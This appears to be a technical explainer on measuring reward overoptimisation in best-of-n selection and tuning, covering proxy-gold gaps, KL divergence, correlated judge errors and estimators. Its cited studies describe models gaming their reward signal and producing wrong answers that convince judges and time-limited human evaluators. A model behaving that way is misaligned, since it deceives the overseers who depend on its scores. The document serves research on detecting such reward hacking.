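# Using the gap between proxy and gold scores to detect overoptimisation in best-of-n selection and tuning

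## Best-of-n selection, proxy scores and gold scores

A language model's answers to the same prompt vary in quality from one run to the next. In best-of-n selection, a developer samples n answers to a prompt, scores each one automatically and keeps the one with the highest score. The score has to be quick to compute because every candidate needs one, and scores of this kind only approximate what the developer wants from an answer, such as correctness or helpfulness. Selecting harder on such a score can keep raising it after the answers have stopped improving, or even while they get worse. This is usually called overoptimisation, and the usual check is to score the selected answers again with an independent measure and track the difference between the two scores. That difference is easy to compute, but it is not enough on its own to establish whether the answers got worse.

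### Proxy and gold

The proxy score determines which answer is selected. It usually comes from a reward model, which is a language model adapted to output a single number instead of text. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person has marked the better one, to give the preferred answer the higher number. The score can also come from a model judge, which is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade answers and needs no such training. The instructions often include a rubric, or list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the score was the weighted fraction met.

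*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, also counts programmatic checkers such as unit tests as proxies, and describes how each kind of proxy tends to fail. Reward models score an authoritative tone or tidy formatting too highly. Model judges have the same blind spots as their underlying model. Checkers test only the final result, so a lucky guess passes.

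The gold score is another measure of quality that plays no part in selection or training. It may come from expert raters, known correct answers or a stronger judge. Cost is the main reason developers do not select by it. The gold judge that Yang and colleagues used was about twenty times as expensive as their proxy judge, so they used it only once every 20 training steps. The gold score is also an imperfect measure of what people want, though a better one than the proxy score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks researchers to state what their independent measure captures and not to treat it as an oracle.

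### One prompt through one round

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* works through an example with five prompts and four answers to each. The answers to the first prompt have proxy scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Lambert gives only the proxy scores, but suppose that the prompt asks why a loaf of bread failed to rise, and that a professional baker gives the same answers gold scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 on the same scale. Best-of-4 keeps the first answer because it has the highest proxy score, although the baker rated the third answer highest.

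To say how much the selection achieved, one needs a starting point, and that is the base policy: the model before any selection or tuning against the proxy. Its four samples average 0.425 on the proxy and 0.45 on gold. Write P for the gain in average proxy score over the base policy and G for the gain in average gold score. The proxy-gold gap is the difference between them:

P = 0.7 − 0.425 = 0.275

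G = 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05

gap = P − G = 0.225

So the selection did help, though by much less than the proxy score suggests. A real study averages these quantities over hundreds of prompts or more, because the gap from one prompt is almost meaningless.

After selection, best-of-n gives the user the highest-scoring answer and leaves the model unchanged. Selection-based tuning instead fine-tunes the model on the selected answers, with the same loss as ordinary instruction tuning, and the next round samples from the changed model. Lambert calls one such pass rejection sampling. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the purpose of repeating it is to match the quality of best-of-n with a single sample, without having to draw n answers to every query. Some implementations pick the top answers across the whole batch instead of the top answer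 to each prompt. In Lambert's example, this selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, which changes the mix of prompts the model learns from. P and G keep the original base policy as their zero point in every round, because resetting it each time would hide a slow drift.

The subtraction also needs a common scale. Reward models output scores with an arbitrary zero, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the standard experiment on the subject, Gao, Schulman and Hilton shifted each model's scores so that the base policy averaged 0, and then rescaled them. Measuring gains from the base policy removes the effect of the arbitrary zero, because adding the same constant to every proxy score doesn't change P. However, the gap still depends on the units. If P is 1.0 and G is 0.8, the gap is 0.2, but if gold is measured in units half the size, G becomes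 1.6 and the gap becomes −0.6. Wahi therefore wants both scores recorded alongside the gap.

### Two senses of overoptimisation

The underlying principle is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist, wrote in 1984 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert traces the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1996 text by Hoskin. Neither version specifies whether the thing being measured also gets worse, and researchers use "overoptimisation" both when it does and when it may not.

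Overoptimisation in the strict sense means that the gold score falls while the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues begin with this sense, writing that too much optimisation against a learned model "eventually hinders the true objective". *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also describes a regime in which "increasing proxy reward strictly decreases true reward". The version that is easiest to apply to best-of-n comes from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues look for a threshold in n beyond which the expected gold score is lower than at the threshold, although the expected proxy score keeps rising. Wahi's formula is simpler and needs only two consecutive measurements, with the proxy score up and the task score down, but with a few hundred prompts sampling error will sometimes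 produce such a pair.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised model scores higher on the proxy even on new prompts, so proxy scores on held-out prompts won't reveal the problem, and detecting it requires a different measure.

The loose sense treats the gap itself as the amount of overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues also use this sense in the same introduction. They compared base policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, found almost the same gap for both, and concluded that the larger model does not overoptimise more. They took the gap to indicate how far the optimisation exploits the proxy. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) divides the proxy and true rewards by the size of their starting values, subtracts the true reward from the proxy, and adds up the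 positive part of the difference over the training run as "cumulative hacking damage". A run in which the true reward rose throughout, but more slowly than the proxy, would still have a positive damage score.

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) shows how much the two senses of overoptimisation can differ. Sahoo and Shenk used reinforcement learning to train a model on yes-or-no legal questions, with a proxy that counted citations, legal jargon and length. Their "Regret Gap", P minus a rescaled G, ended at 1.097, which they read as the total over-optimisation budget consumed. The true reward stayed flat near zero during training, so there was a gap in the logs but no clear decline. Yet accuracy on a separate test set fell from 0.500 to 0.072, because the trained model mostly stopped giving a final answer. The true reward is +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a missing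 one, so the same collapse lowers it on the test set only from 0.10 to about 0.035. The collapse is therefore drastic overoptimisation in the strict sense if accuracy is the gold score, but it is hard to see if the signed reward is used instead.

The loose sense of "overoptimisation" is useful to anyone who takes a proxy gain of 1.0 as a forecast of real improvement and needs to know that the forecast is 0.4 too high. But a developer deciding whether to go from n = 16 to n = 64 needs to know whether the answers will get worse, which is what the strict sense describes. It seems better to use "overoptimisation" only when answers get worse, and to call everything else a widening gap.

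### When a widening gap means a falling gold score

One line of algebra connects the two senses. Take two values of n, say 4 and 16, and write Δ for the change from the smaller to the larger. Since gap = P − G,

Δgap = ΔP − ΔG, and therefore ΔG = ΔP − Δgap.

The expected proxy score cannot fall as n grows, because selection takes the maximum over more candidates. Suppose that ΔP is positive. The gap widens whenever ΔG is smaller than ΔP, but the gold score falls only when the gap grows by more than ΔP.

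Suppose the proxy score P rises from 1.0 to 1.5. If the gold score G rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the gap widens from 0.4 to 0.7. It grows by 0.3, less than the 0.5 increase in P, and the answers are better than before. If G instead falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the gap widens from 0.4 to 1.0. It grows by 0.6, more than the increase in P, and the answers are worse by 0.1. On a plot of the gap against P, G falls as P rises wherever the slope is greater than 1.

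Ordinary noise in the proxy alone can therefore double or triple the gap without any overoptimisation in the strict sense. When the gold score does fall, the fall may account for only a small part of the gap. Yang and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on medical rubrics and tested it on a separate set of medical questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to roughly 28%, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points, but the gold score fell only about three points from its peak. Someone who saw only the gap could not have told whether the gold score had fallen.

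Yang and colleagues decline to interpret the size of their gap, because the gold judge is not ground truth and a fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve by a constant. They treat a gold score that falls while the proxy score rises as the signal of hacking, since no fixed bias can produce that divergence. They concede that this does not rule out errors in the gold judge that change along with the model.

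### KL divergence as a measure of how much selection took place

The number n is an awkward unit for the strength of selection. Going from 1 candidate to 4 changes the returned answers a great deal, and going from 61 to 64 hardly at all. Many researchers therefore plot both scores against the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the base policy. To compute it, take an answer that the selection returns, divide its probability under selection by its probability under the base policy, and take the logarithm; the KL divergence is the average of this over all returned answers. It is zero when selection changes nothing, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The usual formula for best-of-n is

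KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 3.2 nats at n = 64. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* offers an intuition for it: keeping the best of n is something like drawing from the top 1/n of the base policy's answers, which would come to log n, and the formula is slightly lower. The logarithm also means that best-of-n can apply only so much pressure at a reasonable price. Reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000.

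*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. Its counterexample is a model with only two possible answers, equally likely, one of which scores higher. However large n gets, selection can at best return the better answer every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. For the same model, the formula gives 3.2 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

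The error is small when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples. Beirami and colleagues bound it by 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely answer. At moderate n, long free-form answers will usually have probabilities low enough to keep this bound small, whereas short numerical answers and answers to yes-or-no questions will not. The formula is still used as an equality. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses it to convert values of n from 1 to 405 into 0 to 5 nats.

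KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using it to compare the two. The best-of-n formula also doesn't apply to a fine-tuned model, whose divergence has to be estimated from the probabilities that the tuned model and the base policy assign to sampled answers.

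## Choosing a gold score that is independent of the proxy

A gold score is useful only if its errors differ from the proxy's. We can treat each score as an answer's true quality plus an error, part of which the two scores may share. Selection favours answers with high proxy scores, whether quality or error made them high. If selection raises the proxy score by 1.0, for example, 0.5 might come from better answers, 0.3 from shared error and 0.2 from error that only the proxy makes. The gold score then rises by 0.8. The proxy overstated the improvement by 0.5, but the gap is only 0.2 because it excludes the shared error.

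Shared error can also hide a real decline. If further selection lowers true quality by 0.1 and raises the shared error by 0.2, the gold score rises by 0.1.

Noise is a smaller problem. Random errors in the gold score that have nothing to do with the proxy average out over prompts, so a noisy gold score just needs more of them. No number of prompts removes a shared error. A noisy gold score with its own mistakes is therefore usually a better choice than a precise one that repeats the proxy's. (Two good scores will still agree on most answers, because both follow quality. Only their mistakes need to be independent.)

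Developers mostly choose among five kinds of gold score:

| Gold score | Cost per answer | Noise | Errors in common with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Low | Low | Many, if both learned from the same preference data |
| Reward model trained on held-out preference data | Low, but the proxy loses training data | Moderate | Whatever the annotators and the underlying model get wrong |
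| Judge from another model family | Moderate | Moderate, and sensitive to the judge's instructions | Often many, especially between two strong models |
| Human ratings | High | High for quick ratings | Persuasive mistakes, especially if the proxy learned from human ratings |
| Exact match or unit tests | Very low | Almost none | Few, but only some tasks allow such checks |

### Holding out half of the preference data

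The second row has the longest history. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wanted to know how far they could train a model against a reward model before the reward stopped meaning much. Asking people to compare successive versions of the model was slow and expensive, so they borrowed the idea of a test set from supervised learning. They split their human comparisons 50:50 and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one to supply the reward for reinforcement learning and the other only to score the resulting answers. The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave the higher average.

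This method catches errors that arise from which comparisons happened to land in which half, but it misses errors that both halves share. For example, Bai and colleagues noticed that their annotators often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Both reward models would learn to reward broken links, so the gap between their scores would not show the problem. The researchers called their experiments "not conclusive" because the two reward models might fail in correlated ways.

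The method is easy to apply to best-of-n. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) trains two reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, uses one to pick the best of n answers, and tracks how far the other's score falls behind. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports the same test on two public datasets. The scores diverged only at high n on HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues, but from about four candidates on SHP, a dataset of Reddit preferences. The HH-RLHF result is reassuring about the amount of training data, but it doesn't address the broken links.

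A larger reward model has a similar weakness if it learns from the same comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were better at distinguishing strong policies from weak ones, so size does reduce noise, but a larger model can also learn the annotators' biases more accurately. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using their gold reward model to label the proxies' training data, which made its scores correct by definition, but this is only possible in a synthetic experiment.

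### Correlated errors between model judges

A judge from a different developer may still make many of the same mistakes as the proxy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, looking only at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing would produce the same wrong answer a third of the time, but the average was 60%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures.

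Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

Current frontier models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. The three judges were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

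effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This gives 1.4 for the three frontier judges and 3.5 for a panel of ten judges built from small open-weight models, where ρ was 0.21. Some of the correlation among the frontier judges may come from mislabelled pairs, where a judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

The same study found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge. So if the proxy is a small judge, a frontier judge should make mostly different mistakes, at least on ordinary answers. If the proxy is a frontier model, choosing a gold judge from another company adds very little independence, since the correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

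Combining several judges into one gold score does not necessarily help either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed the panel, because majority voting diluted its verdicts with redundant weaker votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster graders. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

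### Wrong answers that convince other judges too

All these correlations describe ordinary answers. Selection should make the problem worse, because it favours answers that the proxy overrates. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether other judges also overrate those answers.

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model had to reply in a fixed format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 0.20. In each of two rounds, it gave four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them itself without an answer key. It then trained on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The gold score was an exact-match check against the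 answer key.

On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938 while accuracy fell from 0.209 to 0.202. Zhou defines the gap as pass rate minus accuracy, which is 0.735 after training. More than two thirds of that gap existed before training, because the untrained judge already passed far too many wrong answers. The gap is 0.229 when measured as the difference between the two scores' gains over the base policy.

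The wrong answers became more convincing. Zhou kept the original judge fixed and found that the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 0.65 to 0.89 on a 128-question subset, although the number of wrong answers barely changed. A control run with exact match as the reward raised accuracy by 0.03 and moved the gap by less than 0.01, so the convincing errors come from the judge's reward rather than from DPO alone.

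Zhou then gave the same answers to judges that had not been used in the training. All of them accepted more of the wrong answers than before. The table shows what would have happened if a developer had used each judge as the gold score. Its last two columns follow from the acceptance rates that Zhou reports for the run with the least inflation, in which P was about 0.20.

| Gold score | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after | Gain in gold score (G) | Measured gap (P − G) |
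|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | none | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.568 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 → 0.918 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 → 0.766 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 → 0.833 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

With Qwen3-8B as the gold score, the developer would have seen both scores rise together with almost no gap between them. The judges from other families did better, but each would still have shown an improvement that did not exist. Llama's figure also overstates how well it did, because Llama began to reject more of the correct answers, which held down its pass rate.

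Even when Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to accept an answer, the panel passed 55% of wrong answers. Zhou also used this panel as the training reward, with Qwen3-14B held out as a separate judge. True accuracy didn't change, but the share of wrong answers that Qwen3-14B accepted rose from 56% to 85%. Adding judges to the proxy can therefore make the remaining judges less useful as gold scores.

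#### Judges that commit to an answer first

Changing the judging procedure worked much better than changing the judge. Zhou's judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when instructed to recompute the solution before scoring, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown. With the same requirement, a Llama judge accepted 3.5%.

A judge that commits to its own answer and accepts only a match will accept a wrong answer only when it independently makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was 0.07 here. The judge with the recompute instruction exceeded that limit tenfold, so seeing the candidate answer must have influenced its supposed recomputation. Zhou also took the training reward from a judge that never saw the candidate answer, and that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

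These results depend on a judge that can solve the problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them when it worked them out for itself, compared with about 20% in the format imposed on the policy, so the experiment gave the judge a large advantage. The rule also requires a final answer that a program can compare, and Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work.

#### How large the gap can get

Zhou's upper limit on the gap takes one line. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

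gap = pass rate − a = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

This bound is true by arithmetic, since no pass rate can exceed 1, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Comparing the gap with its limit is more informative. In the main experiment, the gap reached 0.735 out of a possible 0.791. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy before training was 0.836, and the gap was 0.086 out of a possible 0.164. A small gap on a task that the model already does well is therefore weak evidence that the judge is sound.

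#### The same pattern in best-of-n

Zhou also found the effect without training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and judged them itself, while hidden unit tests provided the gold score. Going from one candidate to 16 raised the gap between the pass rate from the model's judgements and true success from 0.20 to 0.588, but the share of selected programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

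With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the gap at 16 candidates was 0.378, and having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced it to 0.227. With the 1.7B judge, committing first increased the gap slightly, to 0.637, because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong. Zhou found a gap of 0.348 in competition mathematics, but that figure is much less reliable because there were only 30 problems and about a third of the samples had no readable final answer.

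The evidence comes from models of at most 14 billion parameters, and the judge's pass rate does not always become inflated. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B, this happened in three runs out of five. Still, the results are discouraging for a developer who plans to use a second model judge as the gold score, and they are the most direct evidence available.

### Human raters and exact checks

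Human ratings are often the standard for judging everything else, but they are noisy. In the study by Bai and colleagues, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on the better answer only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If noise were the only problem, collecting more ratings would be enough. More seriously, many proxies are trained on human ratings, so answers that exploit the proxy may well appeal to people for the same reasons.

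Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with paid evaluators. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on questions about long stories and on programming problems, and had the evaluators judge answers from before and after this training. Evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Correctness hardly changed, but human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model made for the story questions, from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general reward model, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. A developer using these ratings as the gold score would have recorded an improvement in all three cases.

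Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training setup was faulty, because the code cut the stories so short that most questions became unanswerable, and the reward model received no story at all. When they fixed these problems for the general reward model, and also switched to a newer model and a different prompt, accuracy rose along with the reward. Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in practice and that a reward model without the story resembles a rater without time to read it.

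The critique casts doubt on whether ordinary training produces misleading answers so readily. It matters less for choosing a gold score, because Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, in which evaluators approved more of the wrong answers once training had produced misleading ones. Human ratings are safer when experts have no time limit and can consult the source material, which is roughly how the creators of the story questions established the correct answers.

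Exact checks avoid most of this, but unit tests can also share errors with a proxy. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Evaluators wrote three to five tests for each program, and incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all of them. The full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, exposed the errors. If the proxy uses simple tests, the gold score should use harder tests rather than a few more simple ones.

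Standard benchmarks provide another exact check, though a less direct one. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models to give harmless answers, with a weak reward model as judge. The trained models often beat their starting point in more than 90% of the judge's comparisons, while their average accuracy on seven benchmarks could fall by more than 10%. This drop shows damage that the win rate didn't reveal, but it doesn't prove that the answers became more harmful, because the benchmarks measure general ability rather than harmlessness.

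### How reuse contaminates a gold score

A gold score can also lose its independence when the developer uses it to make decisions. Suppose a developer compares ten settings, such as values of n, training checkpoints or prompts, and keeps the one with the highest gold score. This is best-of-10 with the gold score as the proxy. Even if all ten settings are equally good and each average gold score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average, through luck alone. Reporting it as the result makes G too large and the gap too small.

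The peak in Yang and colleagues' gold curve is good evidence of roughly when to stop. But because the peak is the highest of many noisy readings, a developer who uses it to choose a stopping point should expect a somewhat lower score on new questions.

Evaluating on fresh prompts removes the luck that comes from selecting and evaluating on the same ones. Hossain and colleagues, for example, chose a voting rule with 100 labelled pairs and evaluated it on 200 others. Cross-fitting uses each of two sets of prompts once for selection and once for evaluation, which gives the same protection without losing half the data.

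Fresh prompts don't remove the gold judge's bias, however. If the judge overrates long answers, a developer who chooses among ten checkpoints by its score will tend to pick a long-winded one, and the judge will overrate that checkpoint on new prompts too. Only a different kind of gold score, one not used to choose the checkpoint, can reveal this. In the extreme case, the proxy and gold scores come from the same source. In one experiment, Oh and colleagues used GPT-5 models both to label the training pairs and to evaluate the result, so the win rate measures the proxy score again, however capable the judge is.

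### Checks before relying on a gold score

Most of these checks need a few hundred answers that the developer can reliably mark as right or wrong, using either an answer key or experts with no time limit.

1. Take half of the labelled answers from the base policy and half from the most heavily selected or tuned version, and compare the share of wrong answers that the gold score accepts in each half. If the share rises, the gold score has errors in common with the proxy. An increase as large as that of Qwen3-8B in Zhou's experiment shows up with about 30 wrong answers in each half, but one as small as Llama's takes about 250.

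2. Compute the correlation between the errors of the proxy and those of the gold score on the same answers. Values near 0.07, as between small and frontier judges, are good news, whereas values of 0.4 or more mean that the measured gap will probably be much too small. A low correlation on answers from the base policy is not enough, because selection can raise it.

3. Reword the instructions of a model judge and score the answers again. On the same 1,920 programs, Zhou found that a Llama judge underestimated success by 0.106 with strict instructions and overestimated it by 0.722 with lenient ones. Settle the wording on labelled answers before looking at any gap.

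4. Where answers have a definite final result, make the judge commit to its own answer first. If it still accepts more wrong answers than its own error rate allows, the answer on display is influencing it.

5. Give human raters some answers that the proxy scores highly and that are known to be wrong. Raters who approve most of them can't serve as the gold score for that task without more time or better reference material.

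6. Keep a record of every decision that the gold score has influenced, and set aside some prompts and one other measure of quality that have influenced none.

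## Measuring both scores at every n

With a gold score chosen, the measurement itself takes four steps.

1. Choose a few hundred prompts that played no part in training the proxy, the gold score or the model.
2. Sample the same number of answers, N, to each prompt from the base policy, with the settings the deployed system will use. These answers form the answer pool.
3. Score every answer in the pool with both the proxy and the gold measure.
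4. For each n from 1 to N, compute the average proxy score and the average gold score of the answer that best-of-n would return. Subtract the values at n = 1 to get P, G and the gap.

Aouad and colleagues did this with 128 held-out prompts and 8,192 answers to each. Because the answers come from the base policy, the developer can reuse one pool for any number of proxies. A new proxy only changes how the answers are ranked, so the developer needs to collect the gold scores only once.

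All the answers should come from one model with one set of sampling settings. Shah and Li note in *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) that a pool with four answers from each of two models doesn't behave like eight answers from a single model.

### Averaging over every subset of the pool

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) measured best-of-n in *WebGPT*, a project that trained GPT-3 to answer questions with the help of a web browser. They treated every possible subset of n answers from the pool as one best-of-n trial and averaged the winners' gold scores over all the subsets. The answers are independent samples from the same model, so each subset is as good as n fresh answers. The average is therefore unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly the expected gold score of best-of-n. They considered it too wasteful to run best-of-n many times on fresh answers instead, because each estimate would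 use up n answers that couldn't help with any other n.

A pool of 256 answers has about 10^25 subsets of size 16, but there is no need to list them. Sort the pool by proxy score, from the lowest (i = 1) to the highest (i = N). Answer i wins a subset only if the subset contains it and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. There are i − 1 answers below it, so this happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) subsets out of C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The weight of answer i is therefore

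w_i = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

and the estimated gold score of best-of-n is the sum of w_i × (gold score of answer i). The lowest n − 1 answers get no weight, because too few answers rank below them for them to win.

The same weights give the proxy score and the gap. Gao and colleagues used them for both of their curves, as did *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) with 256 answers per prompt. With thousands of answers, the binomial coefficients become too large for ordinary floating-point numbers. Working with their logarithms, as *Rent-Seeking Language Models* does through the log-gamma function, avoids this. Another way is to start from the top answer, whose weight is n/N, and multiply the weight of each answer i by (i − n)/(i − 1) to get the weight of answer i − 1.

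Here is a pool of four answers to one prompt, with the weights for each n:

| Rank by proxy | Proxy | Gold | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −0.8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |

At n = 2, for example, the gold score is (1/6 × 0.0) + (2/6 × 0.9) + (3/6 × −0.1) = 0.25. The full curves are:

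| n | P | G | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 1.10 |

The gap widens at every step, but the gold score rises before it falls. Going from one answer to two raises the gold score because selection then mostly avoids the worst answer. As n grows further, selection increasingly returns the top-ranked answer, which is slightly worse than average, instead of the third-ranked one, which is the best of the four.

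The subsets must not contain the same answer twice. If a developer draws n answers from the pool at random and puts each one back before the next draw, the sample will often contain duplicates, and selection will be weaker than it would be with n different answers. For this pool, drawing with replacement gives a gold score of +0.16 at n = 4 instead of −0.10, so the developer would miss the fall below the base policy.

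Tied proxy scores also need care, especially when the proxy is a rubric with only a few possible scores. If the top two answers both had a proxy score of 1.0, the formula at n = 4 would give all the weight to whichever one the sorting program places last, so the gold score would be 0.9 or −0.1 depending on their order in the file. The right value is 0.4, because a selector that breaks ties at random would return each answer half the time. Shah and Li get this value by averaging the weights within each group of tied answers. Sorting (proxy, gold) pairs is particularly bad, because many programs then break ties by the gold score, which inflates G.

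The estimator does not correct errors in the gold score itself. Nakano and colleagues used a reward model trained on held-out data as the gold score. They found that its estimates matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but expected it to be too optimistic at much larger n.

### Putting both scores on one scale

Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that any transformation of the proxy that preserves this order leaves the gold curve unchanged. The scale of the proxy therefore can't create or hide a decline in G, but it does change P and so changes the gap.

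The definitions of P and G already subtract the base policy's average from each score. Subtracting each prompt's average instead, as Aouad and colleagues do, gives the same curves. It also shrinks the error bars if they are computed from the recentred values, because it removes the differences between easy and hard prompts.

Standardising divides each score by its standard deviation among the base policy's answers, calculated either across all prompts or among answers to the same prompt. If a proxy's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 between prompts and 0.8 among answers to the same prompt, their overall standard deviation is 1.0. Selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so 0.8 is more relevant, and dividing by 1.0 instead makes P a fifth smaller. Either choice treats one standard deviation of proxy score as worth one standard deviation of gold score, which is not guaranteed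 and is clearly too generous for a weak proxy.

Calibrating avoids that assumption by using data to convert proxy scores into gold scores. In the simplest version, the developer fits a straight line that predicts the gold score from the proxy score. For the pool of four, the line's slope is 0.46, so a proxy gain of 1.0 predicts a gold gain of 0.46. P then becomes a forecast of G, and the gap is how much too high the forecast was.

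Gao and colleagues calibrated differently, by multiplying each proxy's scores by a constant. The difference between a reward model's scores for two answers implies a probability that the first is better. They chose the constant to bring the proxy's probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's on a validation set.

The three choices give quite different gaps for the same four answers:

| n | Recentred only | Standardised | Calibrated with a straight line |
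|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 0.56 |

At n = 4, the largest gap is 2.5 times the smallest, even though the selected answer is the same in each case.

Calibration seems the best default, because it gives a gap in units of gold score, which is easy to interpret. The developer should fit the calibration on different prompts from those used to measure the gap. Otherwise, in the pool of four, a flexible curve could pass through all four points and turn every proxy score into the matching gold score, which would make the gap zero at every n. Even a calibration fitted on separate prompts affects what gap to expect, since a proxy calibrated perfectly for every prompt would show no gap on average. A developer who then tunes the model should fix the scale on the base policy and keep it for every round. Wahi warns against comparing gaps between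 unrelated benchmarks without calibration.

### Ratings that cannot be subtracted

Some judges only compare two answers and pick the better one, without scoring either. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used such judges to train models to write short stories. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The proxies were smaller judges trained on the gold judge's verdicts. The story-writing model then produced two stories per prompt, a proxy judge picked one, and the model trained on these choices with DPO.

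To follow progress, Raychev and colleagues used the judges' comparisons to give each saved version of the model an Elo rating, as in chess. They fitted the ratings separately for each judge. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the judge prefers the higher-rated version.

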